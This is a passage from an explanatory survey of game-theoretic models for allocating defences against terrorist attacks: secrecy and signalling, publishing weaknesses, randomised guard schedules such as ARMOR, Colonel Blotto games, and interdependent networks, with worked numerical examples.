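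A defender may still prefer not to reveal weaker sites that are only slightly easier to protect. If the weak port's vulnerability were 56, 40 and 25, *q* would have to be at least 0.32 to keep the weak type from choosing the even split, but still at most 0.3 for the sturdy type, and no value of *q* meets both conditions. This is consistent with Powell's cautious claim that protecting weaker sites may matter more than secrecy when they are easier to protect.

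### Two different secrets

Bier reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a defender should prefer its allocation to be public. If the attacker cannot see the allocation, the two sides in effect move at the same time. A defender that moves first and openly can choose the allocation it would have chosen in secret or a better one, so it does at least as well. It can also steer the attacker away from the most valuable sites by showing that they are well defended.

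In the first port and bridge example, the attacker valued the sites at 100 and 60, and the defender valued them at 80 and 90. When the attacker could see that the money was split seven and five, the defender expected to lose 24. If the attacker could not see the split, the defender would still choose it in equilibrium, but the attacker would strike the port with probability 9/17 and the bridge otherwise. Hiding the same defences would therefore raise the defender's expected loss by about 10, to about 34.

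Bier and Powell consider different kinds of secret. In Bier's model, an attacker who sees the spending knows how vulnerable each site is, so publishing the budget reveals everything about the defences. Powell's attacker still does not know how vulnerable a site is after seeing the budget. A defender can follow both Bier's and Powell's advice by publishing an allocation that does not depend on the hidden weakness.

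In the original signalling example, the port's condition is worth keeping secret, but also hiding how the money is divided would not reduce the defender's expected losses. An attacker that could not see the division would still toss a coin to choose its target, both types of defender would still split the money evenly, and their expected losses would still be 23 and 13.

Bier lists several limits to the case for openness. A defender that has spent its money badly may prefer to hide that. Some defences, such as air marshals on flights, cannot be spread thinly over every target, so it helps to conceal where they are. An attacker may also be unsure which sites the defender values and treat heavy spending as a clue to which ones matter. The defender might then hide its spending, or protect something unimportant as a decoy. Some attackers, such as certain computer hackers, prize well-defended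 targets, so advertising a defence could attract them.

### Paying to mislead

A defender can also lie about its defences. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, distinguish truthful disclosure, secrecy (sending no signal) and deception (sending a false one). They regard Powell's pooling as a form of secrecy. They also report results from a model Zhuang and Bier published in 2011, in which the two sides meet once. In that model, the defender always prefers the truth if the attacker already knows everything about it except its choice of defences, and if telling the truth costs no more than the alternatives. When the defender has private information, it may strictly prefer secrecy or deception. This fits the comparison of Bier and Powell, since the case for concealment again depends on the attacker not knowing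 something besides the allocation.

Zhuang and colleagues extend the model to several periods. In each period, the defender chooses between short-term measures, such as police patrols, and capital defences that partly last into the next period. It then announces its choice truthfully, lies about it or keeps it secret. In their numerical examples, a truthful announcement adds nothing to the defender's costs, secrecy usually adds 1 and a lie adds 2.

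In one example, a successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker, and each attempt costs it 8. An attack has a one-in-three chance of success against patrols and a one-in-two chance against newly built capital defences. Nine in ten defenders can run patrols at no extra cost. For the rest, patrols cost 4, perhaps because their constituents dislike them. These defenders build capital defences but announce patrols, which together cost them only 2.

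The attacker knows that some patrol announcements are false, but it still expects only 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 from an attack. This is less than the attack's cost of 8, so it stays away. By the next period it has discovered the lie, but half of the old capital defences are still effective. Together with new ones, they cut the chance of success to 40%, which makes an attack worth exactly 8, and the attacker again stays away. The deception gave the defender time to build because most defenders making the same announcement were telling the truth.

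Zhuang and colleagues also find cases in which a defender with unusually effective patrols uses costly secrecy to distinguish itself from a weaker one. In one of these cases, an attack costs 4, and the attacker leaves the secretive defender alone in the second period because it infers that the defender is strong. The weaker defender could also keep quiet, at a cost of 1, and avoid an expected loss of about 6, so this case seems to fail the usual test for a separating equilibrium. When the attack cost is 6, Zhuang and colleagues themselves find that the weaker defender wants to imitate the stronger one, so no equilibrium exists without randomisation.

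Their results come from a computer search over particular numbers, because they could not solve the general model. The results show that lying can be worthwhile, but not how often it is.

### When publishing weaknesses helps

All these defenders can use what they know without telling anyone else, but a government often cannot. The owner of a chemical plant may have to make the repairs, and an outside researcher may be the one who notices the problem. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when a government should release information that could help both terrorists and the people trying to stop them.

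Shapiro and Siegel treat general information separately from information about particular sites. General information, such as technical data on a screening system, can help either side find weaknesses that nobody has noticed. In their example, two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to find a flaw in an American border-screening programme and proposed a remedy, which the programme was adopting.

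Their model of general information is a race. There are *N* possible targets, some of high value and the rest of low value. In each period the attacker examines *a* of them and the government examines *g*. The government fully protects whatever it finds. The attacker pays a cost *C* for each period of searching and must decide in advance how long to search before it strikes the best target it has seen. If it searches for *t* periods, its expected payoff is

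(1 − *gt*/*N*) × [*H* − *P*₀(*H* − *L*)] − *Ct*

Here *H* and *L* are the values of the two kinds of target, and *P*₀ is the probability that none of the *at* targets the attacker has examined has high value. The first factor is the chance that the government has not already found and protected the target. A longer search makes the attacker more likely to find a valuable target but also more likely to find it defended.

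Releasing information raises both *a* and *g*. Suppose there are 100 targets, five worth 100 each and the rest worth 20 each, and each period of searching reduces the attacker's payoff by 1.

| | Attacker examines per period | Government examines per period | Periods of search | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 2 | 5 | 5 | 40.0 |
| Release doubles both rates | 4 | 10 | 3 | 40.9 |
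| Release helps the government more | 4 | 15 | 2 | 33.4 |
| Release helps the government much more | 4 | 45 | 0 | 20 |

Doubling both rates hurts the defender slightly, because the attacker uses fewer resources to examine each target. But if release triples the government's rate, the expected loss falls by a sixth even though the attacker is searching twice as fast. In the last row, the attacker gives up searching and settles for a low-value target. The case for release is stronger when the government's side finds weaknesses more efficiently relative to the attacker. Shapiro and Siegel reach the same general conclusion for an attacker that can decide after each period whether to continue.

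They think governments usually have this advantage, since they can draw on universities, companies and independent analysts. Small underground groups have little capacity for research, although groups with safe havens, such as al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s, have devoted people to it. The assumption that a defender will fix the weaknesses it finds is more doubtful, because a defender with a fixed budget may find far more than it can afford to repair. The attacker could then benefit from learning about the rest.

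#### Information about a particular site

When the government already knows of a weakness, releasing the details may help others repair it but will also alert any attacker that had missed it. In the *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel derive a threshold for the simplest case, in which release makes the attacker certain to know about the site. Let *p* be the probability that it knows already, *v*₀ the vulnerability without release and *v*₁ the vulnerability with it. Ignoring other sites, the government should publish if

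*p* > *v*₁(*L* + *B*)/(*v*₀*L*)

where *L* is now the loss from a successful attack and *B* is the extra political cost of an attack on a site whose weaknesses the government had published. Suppose release would cut the vulnerability from 0.8 to 0.4 and *L* is 100. Without a political cost, the government should publish if the attacker is more than 50% likely to know about the site already. If *B* is 20, the threshold rises to 60%.

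Publishing a weakness makes more sense when it is easy to observe and the owner has done little about it. A private owner may underinvest because it would bear only part of the damage from an attack, and public exposure can pressure it to do more. Shapiro and Siegel say that critical official reports on American nuclear plant security helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Publication makes less sense when the weakness is obscure and outsiders could do little to repair it.

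When there are several sites, releasing information can also shift an attack to a site that the government values more, so the government has to consider the sites together.

The government could instead tell only the people who need to know. Shapiro and Siegel think this can work for a known weakness, since the government can contact the owner and a few experts directly. They are less hopeful about general information, because officials may not know which experts could use it or what those experts would need. Selective sharing also puts no public pressure on an owner who would rather not pay.

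When Shapiro and Siegel add a budget to their model, they find that a government with more money should release at least as much information in total. This follows largely from their assumption that information makes each unit of defensive spending more effective. They also assume that the attacker learns nothing about a site from the spending on it, which rules out the main danger in Powell's model, that spending reveals which sites are weak. Their result therefore applies best where publishing information improves the defences and the attacker can learn little from the budget.

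They tested their account of good practice against a survey of 186 American homeland security officials, most of them in federal, state or local government. Of these, 97% said that protective resources had grown since 2000, and 79% said that terrorists knew more about potential targets. In the model, both changes favour openness, yet 67% said secrecy had increased, and 60% thought the changes in information control had left society no safer or made it less safe. Fear of blame may explain some of this. Of the officials, 53% thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness and terrorists then attacked it, and 40% gave that possibility a lot of weight in their decisions. The survey records opinions, so it cannot show that more openness would have prevented attacks, but it suggests that *B*, the political cost in the threshold, influences what officials choose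 to keep secret.

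## Visible, hidden and randomised defences

An attacker may know how much a government spends on protection but not where it spends the money. In a zero-sum game where the defender can divide the money freely, this secrecy doesn't change the best allocation or the expected loss. But a guard can be in only one place at a time, so a defender using guards or patrols gains a great deal by being unpredictable.

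### Money the attacker cannot see

Golany and colleagues assume that both sides choose at the same time, so their attacker never sees the defences. Their linear program for the defender has a companion, called its dual, which finds the attacker's best probabilities. With one kind of resource, and *p*ᵢ for the probability of striking site *i*, the attacker has to

maximise Σ *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ − *C*ξ

subject to *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ ≤ ξ for every site *i*

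and Σ *p*ᵢ ≤ 1, with no negative amounts.

The sum Σ *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ is the expected damage without defences. A unit of money at site *i* saves *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ on average, so ξ is the most that one unit can save anywhere, and *C*ξ is the most that the whole budget can save. The attacker wants to hit valuable sites, but has to spread its probabilities so that no single site is clearly the best place for the defender to spend money.

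In the example with sites worth 100, 60, 40 and 10 and a budget of 60, the attacker could divide its probability equally among the top one, two, three or four sites:

| Sites the attacker might strike | Damage without defences | Most the budget can save | Damage the attacker can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 and 2 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 66.7 | 20 | 46.7 |
| All four | 52.5 | 15 | 37.5 |

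The attacker's best plan is to toss a coin between sites 1 and 2, which yields an expected loss of 50 however the defender spends its money. The defender can hold the loss to 50 wherever the attack falls by spending 50 units on site 1 and 10 on site 2, as the equalising rule recommends. The two programs always have the same optimal value, so neither side would gain by seeing the other's plan.

Concealment does restrict the attacker. It can strike either site if it sees the 50–10 split, but it has to randomise if it doesn't, because a defender that was sure site 1 would be attacked would move the other 10 units there and lose only 40. Among the sites that tie, the attacker strikes most often where spending reduces the loss least. In the earlier variant where site 2 was half as easy to defend and the budget was 110, the attacker strikes site 2 half the time and sites 1 and 3 a quarter of the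 time each.

### Guards that cannot be split

Suppose the defender has one guard and two sites. Site 1 is worth 100 to both players, and site 2 is worth 60. The guard stops any attack at its site, and an attack on the other site always succeeds. If the guard always stands at site 1, the attacker strikes site 2 and the defender loses 60. If it always stands at site 2, the attacker strikes site 1 and the defender loses 100.

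The defender does better by drawing lots each morning. If it posts the guard at site 1 with probability *q*, the expected payoffs are

site 1: 100(1 − *q*)

site 2: 60*q*

The two expected losses are equal when *q* is 0.625, and each is then 37.5. This is the equalising rule applied to probabilities instead of money. In this example, choosing the site with a fair coin reduces the expected loss from 60 to 50 through unpredictability alone, and weighting the choice towards the more valuable site reduces it further to 37.5.

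The defender is no worse off if the attacker knows the probabilities, but the attacker must not know where the guard is on a given day. If it could see the guard before striking, it would hit site 2 on 62.5% of days and site 1 on the others, for an average loss of 75. The defender would then do better to keep the guard at site 1 permanently.

With several guards, the defender also has to turn the probabilities into a rota. Suppose it has two guards for the four sites. The equalising rule covers site 1 on 80.6% of days, site 2 on 67.7% and site 3 on 51.6%, which adds up to two guards a day, and it leaves site 4 open. Each day the guards leave one of the first three sites uncovered:

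| Posts for the day | Share of days |
|---|---|
| Sites 1 and 2 | 48.4% |
| Sites 1 and 3 | 32.3% |
| Sites 2 and 3 | 19.4% |

The expected loss is 19.4, compared with 40 if the two guards always stood at sites 1 and 2. Iqbal and colleagues note that identical guards can carry out any set of coverage probabilities that adds up to no more than the number of guards, provided that nothing restricts which sites they can cover together.

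Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2026), in *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, find the same contrast in a more general setting, where the two sides also play a smaller game at each site. An equilibrium generally requires random allocations when forces are indivisible. If forces can be divided, a fixed allocation is enough when only the defender has forces to allocate, the result depends on the worst-protected site, and payoffs change smoothly with the allocation. A fixed allocation is easier to carry out where randomising is impractical.

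### Schedules for airports, air marshals and ports

Computer scientists call the guard problem a Stackelberg security game. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) give each site four payoffs, two for each player, depending on whether the site is guarded when the attacker strikes. A guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the payoffs need not be zero-sum. The defender commits to a set of probabilities for guarding the sites. The attacker learns these probabilities, perhaps through long surveillance, and picks its best target without knowing that day's schedule. As in Powell's 2009 theorem, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

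Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on this game since August 2007. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the system, whose name stands for Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes. It schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols of the terminals. Experts estimate the payoffs for several types of attacker, and the program calculates the best probabilities and draws each schedule from them. The police can override the schedule.

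A related system, IRIS, assigns armed air marshals to commercial flights. This is a harder problem because a marshal has to fly a tour that returns to its starting point, so one assignment covers several flights. The Transportation Security Administration tested another system, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports, and the Coast Guard has used PROTECT to plan port patrols. Other versions schedule fare inspections on public transport and patrols against poachers.

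#### If the attacker is not watching

Surveillance is costly, and some defences, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe. A defender may therefore not know whether the attacker has learned the defender's probabilities of protecting each target. Korzhyk and colleagues ask whether the defender should use the Stackelberg plan or the plan for a game in which both sides move at once.

They prove that the defender often does not have to choose between planning for a simultaneous game and planning for a Stackelberg game. In the simultaneous game, the defender's equilibrium plans are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff, even when the two sides value sites differently. The best Stackelberg plan is one of these if a guard assigned to a group of sites could also cover any smaller part of the group. This result extends Powell's theorem from money to guards. The condition holds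 for the Los Angeles checkpoints, where each team covers one place, and for port patrols.

The defender's plan is the same in both games, but hiding it can raise the expected loss, as with the port and the bridge. Suppose the attacker still values the two sites at 100 and 60, but the defender would lose 80 at site 1 and 90 at site 2. The defender still guards site 1 with probability 0.625. If the attacker knows this probability, it strikes site 1, and the defender's expected loss is 30. If the attacker doesn't know it, it strikes site 1 with probability 9/17 and site 2 otherwise, and the expected loss rises to about 42.

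Air marshals do not meet the condition, because they cannot skip part of a tour. Korzhyk and colleagues show what can go wrong in an example with four targets, where one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker cares little about targets 3 and 4. The defender would much rather see an attack on target 1 than on target 2, but if the guard covers both more than half the time, the attacker prefers target 2. The defender's best visible plan is to cover them only half the time, so that the attacker still chooses target 1. This gives the defender a payoff of 9.5.

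That plan fails if the attacker cannot see it. Leaving targets 1 and 2 uncovered no longer influences the attacker's choice, so the defender always covers them, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2. A marshal could in principle fly part of a tour as an ordinary passenger, but the attacker would have to believe the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking. The counterexample is unusual, because Korzhyk and colleagues find that in randomly generated games where the condition fails, the Stackelberg plan is still nearly always an equilibrium plan of the simultaneous game.

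The attacker also needs to know more in the simultaneous game. When the defender publishes its probabilities, the attacker needs to know only its own values, but without those probabilities it must also know the defender's values to work out what the defender will do.

#### How much depends on ties

When the defender loses 80 or 90, its best plan makes the two sites equally attractive to the attacker and relies on the attacker choosing site 1. If the attacker chose site 2, the defender would lose about 56 instead of 30. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this fragility is typical. If the payoffs in a leader-follower game are drawn at random, then with probability one the leader's best plan is unique, and whenever that plan involves randomising, the follower has another reply that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. They also show that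 the leader's extra loss is unlikely to be small when the payoffs are drawn from a wide range. The problem cannot arise in a zero-sum game, because any two replies that give the follower the same payoff also give the leader the same payoff.

Their theorem does not strictly apply to most security games. An attack on an unguarded site has the same result no matter which other site the guard is at, so with three or more sites, the payoffs follow a pattern that random draws would almost never produce. But the example has the same weakness, and so does any plan that leaves the attacker indifferent between sites that matter differently to the defender.

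As with money, the defender can fix this by giving up a little payoff so that the attacker clearly prefers one site. If the defender guards site 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.625, the attacker expects 40 there and 36 at site 2, and the defender's expected loss rises only from 30 to 32. A smaller shift would increase the loss by less, but Bulinski and colleagues warn that a plan too close to the tie leaves the defender exposed to an attacker that makes small mistakes or accepts small sacrifices.

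### What the evaluations measured

Nobody has measured how many attacks these systems prevented. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, say that deterrence is generally impossible to measure directly because it would require counting attacks that did not happen. Switching the Los Angeles system off on some days for comparison would be impractical and possibly unethical. *Security Applications* (2009), a short account of lessons from the airport and air marshal systems, says that laboratory experiments are not fully satisfying either, because they leave out features of the real problem.

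Taylor and his colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop the system, therefore collected several kinds of indirect evidence. The most striking was a calculation from the model itself, in which three dog teams on the program's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probabilities. The calculation assumes that the experts' payoffs are correct and the attacker is rational, so it measures how much the optimisation adds if the model is right.

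They also quadrupled the defender's loss from every successful attack, which left the schedules for one and three checkpoints unchanged and altered the schedule for two only slightly. The defender's payoff was similar whether an indifferent attacker chose the best target for the defender, the worst, or one at random. The danger that Bulinski and colleagues describe was therefore small for the payoffs in these tests. Other errors could matter more, since Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

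In laboratory games, paid volunteers played attackers trying to take gold guarded by pirates, who represented the airport police. The program's schedules did better than schedules with equal probabilities in every condition, from no information about the defences to full information. This is evidence that the method works against people who do not reason perfectly, though volunteers may behave differently from terrorists.

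The operational record is the weakest evidence. In January 2009, seven stops at the airport's checkpoints turned up firearms. Taylor and colleagues call the record encouraging but not conclusive. They give no figure for an earlier month, and carrying a gun does not show that someone was planning an attack. Even a comparison with earlier years would have been hard to interpret, because the airport began randomising its checkpoints at about the time a larger security budget allowed it to run several. It had previously staffed one a day in a fixed, repeating order.

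Airport police leaders said the system had made travellers safer, outside specialists considered it a key part of the airport's defences, and the police had not overridden its schedules. Together these results make a good case that weighted random schedules are better than fixed or evenly random ones, but they do not give a budget office an estimate of attacks avoided per dollar.

### When both sides divide a force

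In security games, the attacker picks a target, whereas in the Colonel Blotto game both sides divide their forces among battlefields at the same time and usually have to randomise. Afiouni and colleagues observe that each side wants to win a battlefield narrowly or lose it by a wide margin, because any surplus force is wasted.

Suppose two colonels with equal armies are fighting over three equally valuable hills, and each has 60 units that he can divide as finely as he likes. In one solution, each colonel draws a random number between 0 and 40 and sends that many units to the first hill. If the number is below 20, he sends 20 more units to the second hill than to the first; otherwise, he sends 20 fewer. He sends the rest to the third hill. A draw of 10 gives 10, 30 and 20, and a draw of 35 gives 35, 15 and 10.

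Under this recipe, the force at each hill is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 40. An enemy that sends *y* units to a hill, up to 40, wins it with probability *y*/40. With 60 units, the enemy therefore wins 60/40 = 1.5 hills on average, or fewer if it sends more than 40 to one hill. Neither colonel can do better than an even result against it, so the recipe is an equilibrium plan for both.

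It is hard to make the forces at each hill look random while ensuring that they always add up to the budget. It is much harder when the armies are unequal. The stronger side can still use the recipe, which holds an enemy with 50 units to 1.25 hills on average, but the weaker side needs a different plan. According to Paarporn and Marden, the economist Brian Roberson found a method in 2006 for unequal armies and any number of equally valuable battlefields, and his result prompted much of the recent research. There is still no general formula for battlefields that differ in value.

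Armies made up of whole units complicate the analysis further. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* studies this case through a related game, Colonel Lotto, which pairs the two sides' groups of soldiers at random instead of by location. The two games have the same value, and each optimal plan for Colonel Lotto can be converted into one for Colonel Blotto that treats all battlefields alike. The General Lotto game, in which budgets hold only on average, is simpler still and is useful for linked targets.

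Powell's model avoids these difficulties because the attacker strikes once and a little more defence makes an attack only a little less likely to succeed. That seems to describe fences and reinforced buildings better than Blotto does. Blotto fits better when both sides commit troops or computing power to many contests at once and a small advantage can decide each one.

### When moving first helps

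The defender can gain from moving first if it can deter the attacker from striking at all. Wu and Amin (2018), in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, compare the two orders of play in a game where the defender pays for each site it secures and the attacker pays a fixed cost to strike one site. A secured site is completely safe, the attacker can choose not to attack, and both sides may randomise.

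Suppose the two sites are again worth 100 and 60 to both sides, and an attack costs the attacker 20. To make both sites unattractive, the defender has to secure site 1 at least 80% of the time and site 2 at least two thirds of the time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of securing a site:

| Cost of securing a site full time | Coverage of sites 1 and 2, hidden | Chance of attack, hidden | Defender's total cost, hidden | Coverage of sites 1 and 2, visible | Chance of attack, visible | Defender's total cost, visible |
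|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80%, 67% | 53% | 40 | 80%, 67% | 0% | 29.3 |
| 50 | 40%, 0% | 100% | 80 | 80%, 67% | 0% | 73.3 |
| 70 | 40%, 0% | 100% | 88 | 40%, 0% | 100% | 88 |

When security costs 20, the defender covers the sites equally often in both games, but only visible coverage prevents every attack, as in Zhuang and Bier's model. At 50, the defender gains from moving first only if it covers the sites more often than it would in secret. At 70, deterrence costs more than it saves, so the order of moves makes no difference.

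In this example, the thresholds are 37.5 and 56.25. Wu and Amin prove that there are always two thresholds for a given cost of attack, and that the defender gains nothing by moving first above the higher one. Below it, the defender must secure every site worth attacking, because the attacker could target any that were left out.

In their model, the defender and attacker know each other's costs and values, and the attacker observes the coverage probabilities exactly. They cite earlier work in which a little noise in what the second player observes can completely remove the first player's advantage. A defender that hopes to deter attacks therefore has to make its protection visible as well as adequate.

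#### Attacks that destroy their targets

All these games end after one attack. In a revised version of their paper, Iqbal and colleagues add a repeated game in which each target stands until a successful strike destroys it, and the defender chooses new coverage probabilities each period. They find that guarding a target can make it more attractive to attack.

Their example has three targets, two periods and one guard. Attacking target 1 is safe but gains the attacker little, 1 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. Attacking either of the others gains 4 if it is unguarded but loses 7 if it is guarded. The attacker has to strike in both periods, so it would like target 1 to survive as a safe option for the second. If it destroys target 1 in the first period, it gains 1 but can expect to lose 1.5 in the second, when only the risky targets remain. If it strikes target 1 when it is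 guarded, the target survives, and the attacker gains nothing in the first period but can expect to gain about 0.6 in the second.

A defender that looked only one period ahead would guard target 1 most often, 38% of the time. One that looks two periods ahead never guards target 1, covers each of the other two targets about 45% of the time, and leaves the guard idle for the remaining 10%, even though the guard costs nothing to use.

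The result depends on the attacker being forced to strike. When Iqbal and colleagues let the attacker wait, the defender in the example goes back to using the guard all the time and gives target 1 the largest share. They also searched several thousand similar games in which the attacker could wait and found none where guarding a target made it more attractive. The effect may matter for a military force already committed to battle, but governments have little reason to leave guards idle because of it, since terrorist groups can usually wait.

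## Several attacks at once and infrastructure whose parts depend on each other

Powell's attacker strikes only once, which is a poor assumption for a group that can send out several teams. His basic model also assumes that losing one site does not change the value of any other. That assumption suits a power grid or a pipeline poorly, because the harm from losing one part depends on which other parts still work.

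### Planning for more than one attack

In the first example of the port and the bridge, the defender spent seven units on the port and five on the bridge, so that an attack on either would cause an expected loss of 30. If the attacker can strike both, the defender's expected loss under this division is 60. The attacker no longer has to choose between them, so the defender should follow the ordinary economic rule of spending where the marginal return is highest. Each unit prevents an expected loss of 10 at the port and 6 at the bridge, so the defender should make the port completely safe and spend the remaining two units on the bridge.

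| Units on port | Units on bridge | Expected loss from one attack | Expected loss from two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 2 | 48 | 48 |

A defender unsure how many attacks to expect should switch to the second division only if it thinks the probability of two attacks is above 60%.

When there are more sites than attacks, the attacker can still choose which sites to attack. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (2017) gives each side a budget to divide among many sites. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender's spending has the same total marginal effect at every site. This total combines a direct and an indirect effect, as in Zhuang and Bier's model.

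The researchers found that a defender who assumes a single attack when several may come has higher expected losses than one who follows this plan. This is unsurprising, since the best plan against several attacks cannot do worse against them than any other plan, but the size of the difference depends on the data.

A defender with a small budget should spend a larger share of it on its most valuable site than a richer defender should. As the defender's budget grows, an attack on that site becomes less likely. An attacker with more money spreads it over more sites and concentrates less on the most valuable one.

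In *Modeling a Multi-target Attacker-defender Game with Multiple Attack Types*, Zhang and Zhuang (2019) also let the attacker choose among methods such as hijacking and bombing. They estimate the model from historical data and find that expected loss depends heavily on how cost-effective the defences against hijacking and bombing are.

#### Guards against several attackers

When there is a single attack and each guard covers one site, the defender's best plan against an attacker who can observe it is also an equilibrium plan against one who cannot. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk et al.) shows that this may not hold when there are several simultaneous attacks.

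Suppose there are three sites, one guard and two attackers who must choose different sites. Site 1 is so prestigious that one attacker strikes it whether or not it is guarded. The defender loses 100 there if the site is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The other attacker chooses between site 2, which is worth 50 to that attacker and 80 to the defender, and site 3, which is worth 40 to that attacker and 10 to the defender. A guard at either of these two sites stops any attack there.

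If the attackers can learn the probabilities, the defender should post the guard at site 2 on one day in five. This lowers site 2's expected payoff to 40, so the second attacker is willing to choose site 3 instead. The defender loses 20 on average at site 1 and 10 at site 3, for a total of 30.

If the attackers cannot learn the probabilities, posting the guard at site 2 no longer deters anyone from attacking it. The guard always does more good at site 1, where an attack is certain, so the defender keeps the guard there. The second attacker works this out and strikes site 2, and the defender loses 80.

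Visible plans are also much harder to calculate. Korzhyk and his co-authors give an efficient method to find an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, which adds guards gradually and adjusts the equilibrium as it goes. They prove that finding the best visible plan is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known for all cases and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### Weakest links and best shots

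In the examples so far, each successful attack adds its own loss. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, study systems in which the losses depend on each other. They define two extreme types of network:

- A weakest-link network fails if the attacker wins at any one of its sites. Pumping stations along a single pipeline are an example.
- A best-shot network survives if the defender holds any one of its sites. An example is a set of back-up generators that can each carry the whole load.

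Their system can contain any mixture of such networks, and the attacker succeeds by bringing down at least one. Both sides commit their forces at the same time. The larger force wins at each site, with ties going to the defender. Neither side has a fixed budget, but each unit of force costs 1. The attacker can therefore choose how many sites to strike, including none. Kovenock and Roberson criticise Powell, Bier and others for fixing the number of attacks in advance, usually at one.

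The result depends on how exposed the system is. Each site in a weakest-link network adds 1 to the exposure *E*, while a best-shot network with *n* sites adds only 1/*n* in total. If *v*ᴅ is what the defender gains by keeping the system running and *v*ᴀ is what the attacker gains by stopping it, the defender's relative strength is

α = *v*ᴅ/(*v*ᴀ*E*)

When α is at least 1, the attacker attacks with probability 1/α. When α is below 1, the attacker always attacks, and the defender leaves the whole system undefended with probability 1 − α.

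Suppose a system needs three pumping stations and at least one of two generators, and let *v*ᴅ be 70 and *v*ᴀ be 10. The exposure is 3 + 1/2 = 3.5, so α is 2. The table also shows what happens if the defender adds a fourth station to the pipeline or a third generator. The defender's total cost is its average spending plus its expected loss.

| System | Exposure | Chance of an attack on the pumps | Chance of an attack on the generators | Defender's total cost |
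|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pumps, 2 generators | 3.5 | 43% | 7% | 35 |
| 4 pumps, 2 generators | 4.5 | 57% | 7% | 45 |
| 3 pumps, 3 generators | 3.33 | 43% | 5% | 33.3 |

Although the attacker may strike as often as it likes, it never attacks more than one network at a time, and it never attacks more than one pump. This is because the defender can draw one random amount between 0 and 10 and send that amount to every pump. If the attacker sends 6 units to one pump and 4 to another, it succeeds whenever the defender's amount is below 6, which happens 60% of the time. Sending 6 units to a single pump gives the same chance, so the other 4 units are wasted.

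The roles are reversed at the generators, where the defender protects at most one, chosen at random, and an attacker that wants to bring down the network has to hit them all.

This result gives some support to the assumption of a single attack, but only for systems where one successful attack is enough and the larger force reliably wins. Kovenock and Roberson contrast their result with a 2007 model by Clark and Konrad, in which each side's chance of winning at a site equals its share of the total force there. In that model, a small force always has some chance of winning, and the attacker strikes every site in a weakest-link network.

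#### Keeping a network connected

Many real networks mix the two types. In *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) consider a defender that needs every surviving part of a network to be able to reach every other. The attacker has to destroy a cut set, a group of sites whose loss splits the network. A cut set is minimal if destroying only some of its sites would not split the network. Each minimal cut set is a best-shot network, because the defender needs to hold only one site in it. The network as a whole is a weakest-link system, because losing any one cut set splits it.

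In a line of four stations, losing either of the two inner ones splits the line, so each is a cut set by itself and the exposure is 2. Linking the two ends makes a ring, which the attacker can split only by destroying two opposite stations. There are two such pairs, and each adds a half, so the exposure falls to 1. If connection is worth 40 to the defender and breaking it is worth 10 to the attacker, the new link cuts the chance of an attack from 50% to 25% and the defender's total cost from 20 to 10.

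This simple sum works only if no station belongs to two minimal cut sets. The order of moves matters too. Kovenock and Roberson report that Dziubiński and Goyal studied a defender that moves first, in view of the attacker, and can make a station perfectly safe. That defender protects either nothing or the smallest set of stations that keeps the network connected.

### Five weak points and a budget

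The General Lotto game is an easier-to-solve version of the problem facing a defender with a fixed budget. Each side has to meet its budget only on average, so it can spend more on some days and less on others. This assumption suits guards' overtime or rented computing power better than concrete barriers.

If one side has *X* units on average and the other has *Y*, the first side wins this share of the total value:

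*X*/(2*Y*) if *X* is less than *Y*

1 − *Y*/(2*X*) if *X* is at least *Y*

An army of 50 facing an army of 60 therefore wins 50/120 of the value. With three equal hills, that is 1.25 hills, the same as in the earlier Blotto example. The share doesn't depend on the number of battlefields or their separate values. Paarporn and Marden explain that a weaker side can do better in General Lotto than in Blotto, but the results are close once there are about ten battlefields.

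The number of battlefields matters a great deal if the defender has to win them all. Paarporn and Marden consider a system with *n* weak points, any one of which is enough for a breach. The defender's chance of keeping the system secure equals the share it would win in an ordinary General Lotto game against an attacker with *n* times the budget, so the formula above applies with *nY* in place of *Y*.

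If the attacker has 20 units on average and there are five weak points, the defender does as well as it would in a single contest against an attacker with 100 units.

| Defender's budget | Chance of staying secure, one weak point | Chance of staying secure, five weak points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10% |
| 50 | 80% | 25% |
| 100 | 90% | 50% |
| 200 | 95% | 75% |
| 500 | 98% | 90% |

A defender that wants to be 90% secure needs 100 units of money if it has one weak point and 500 if it has five. In general, the money needed to maintain a given level of security is proportional to the number of weak points.

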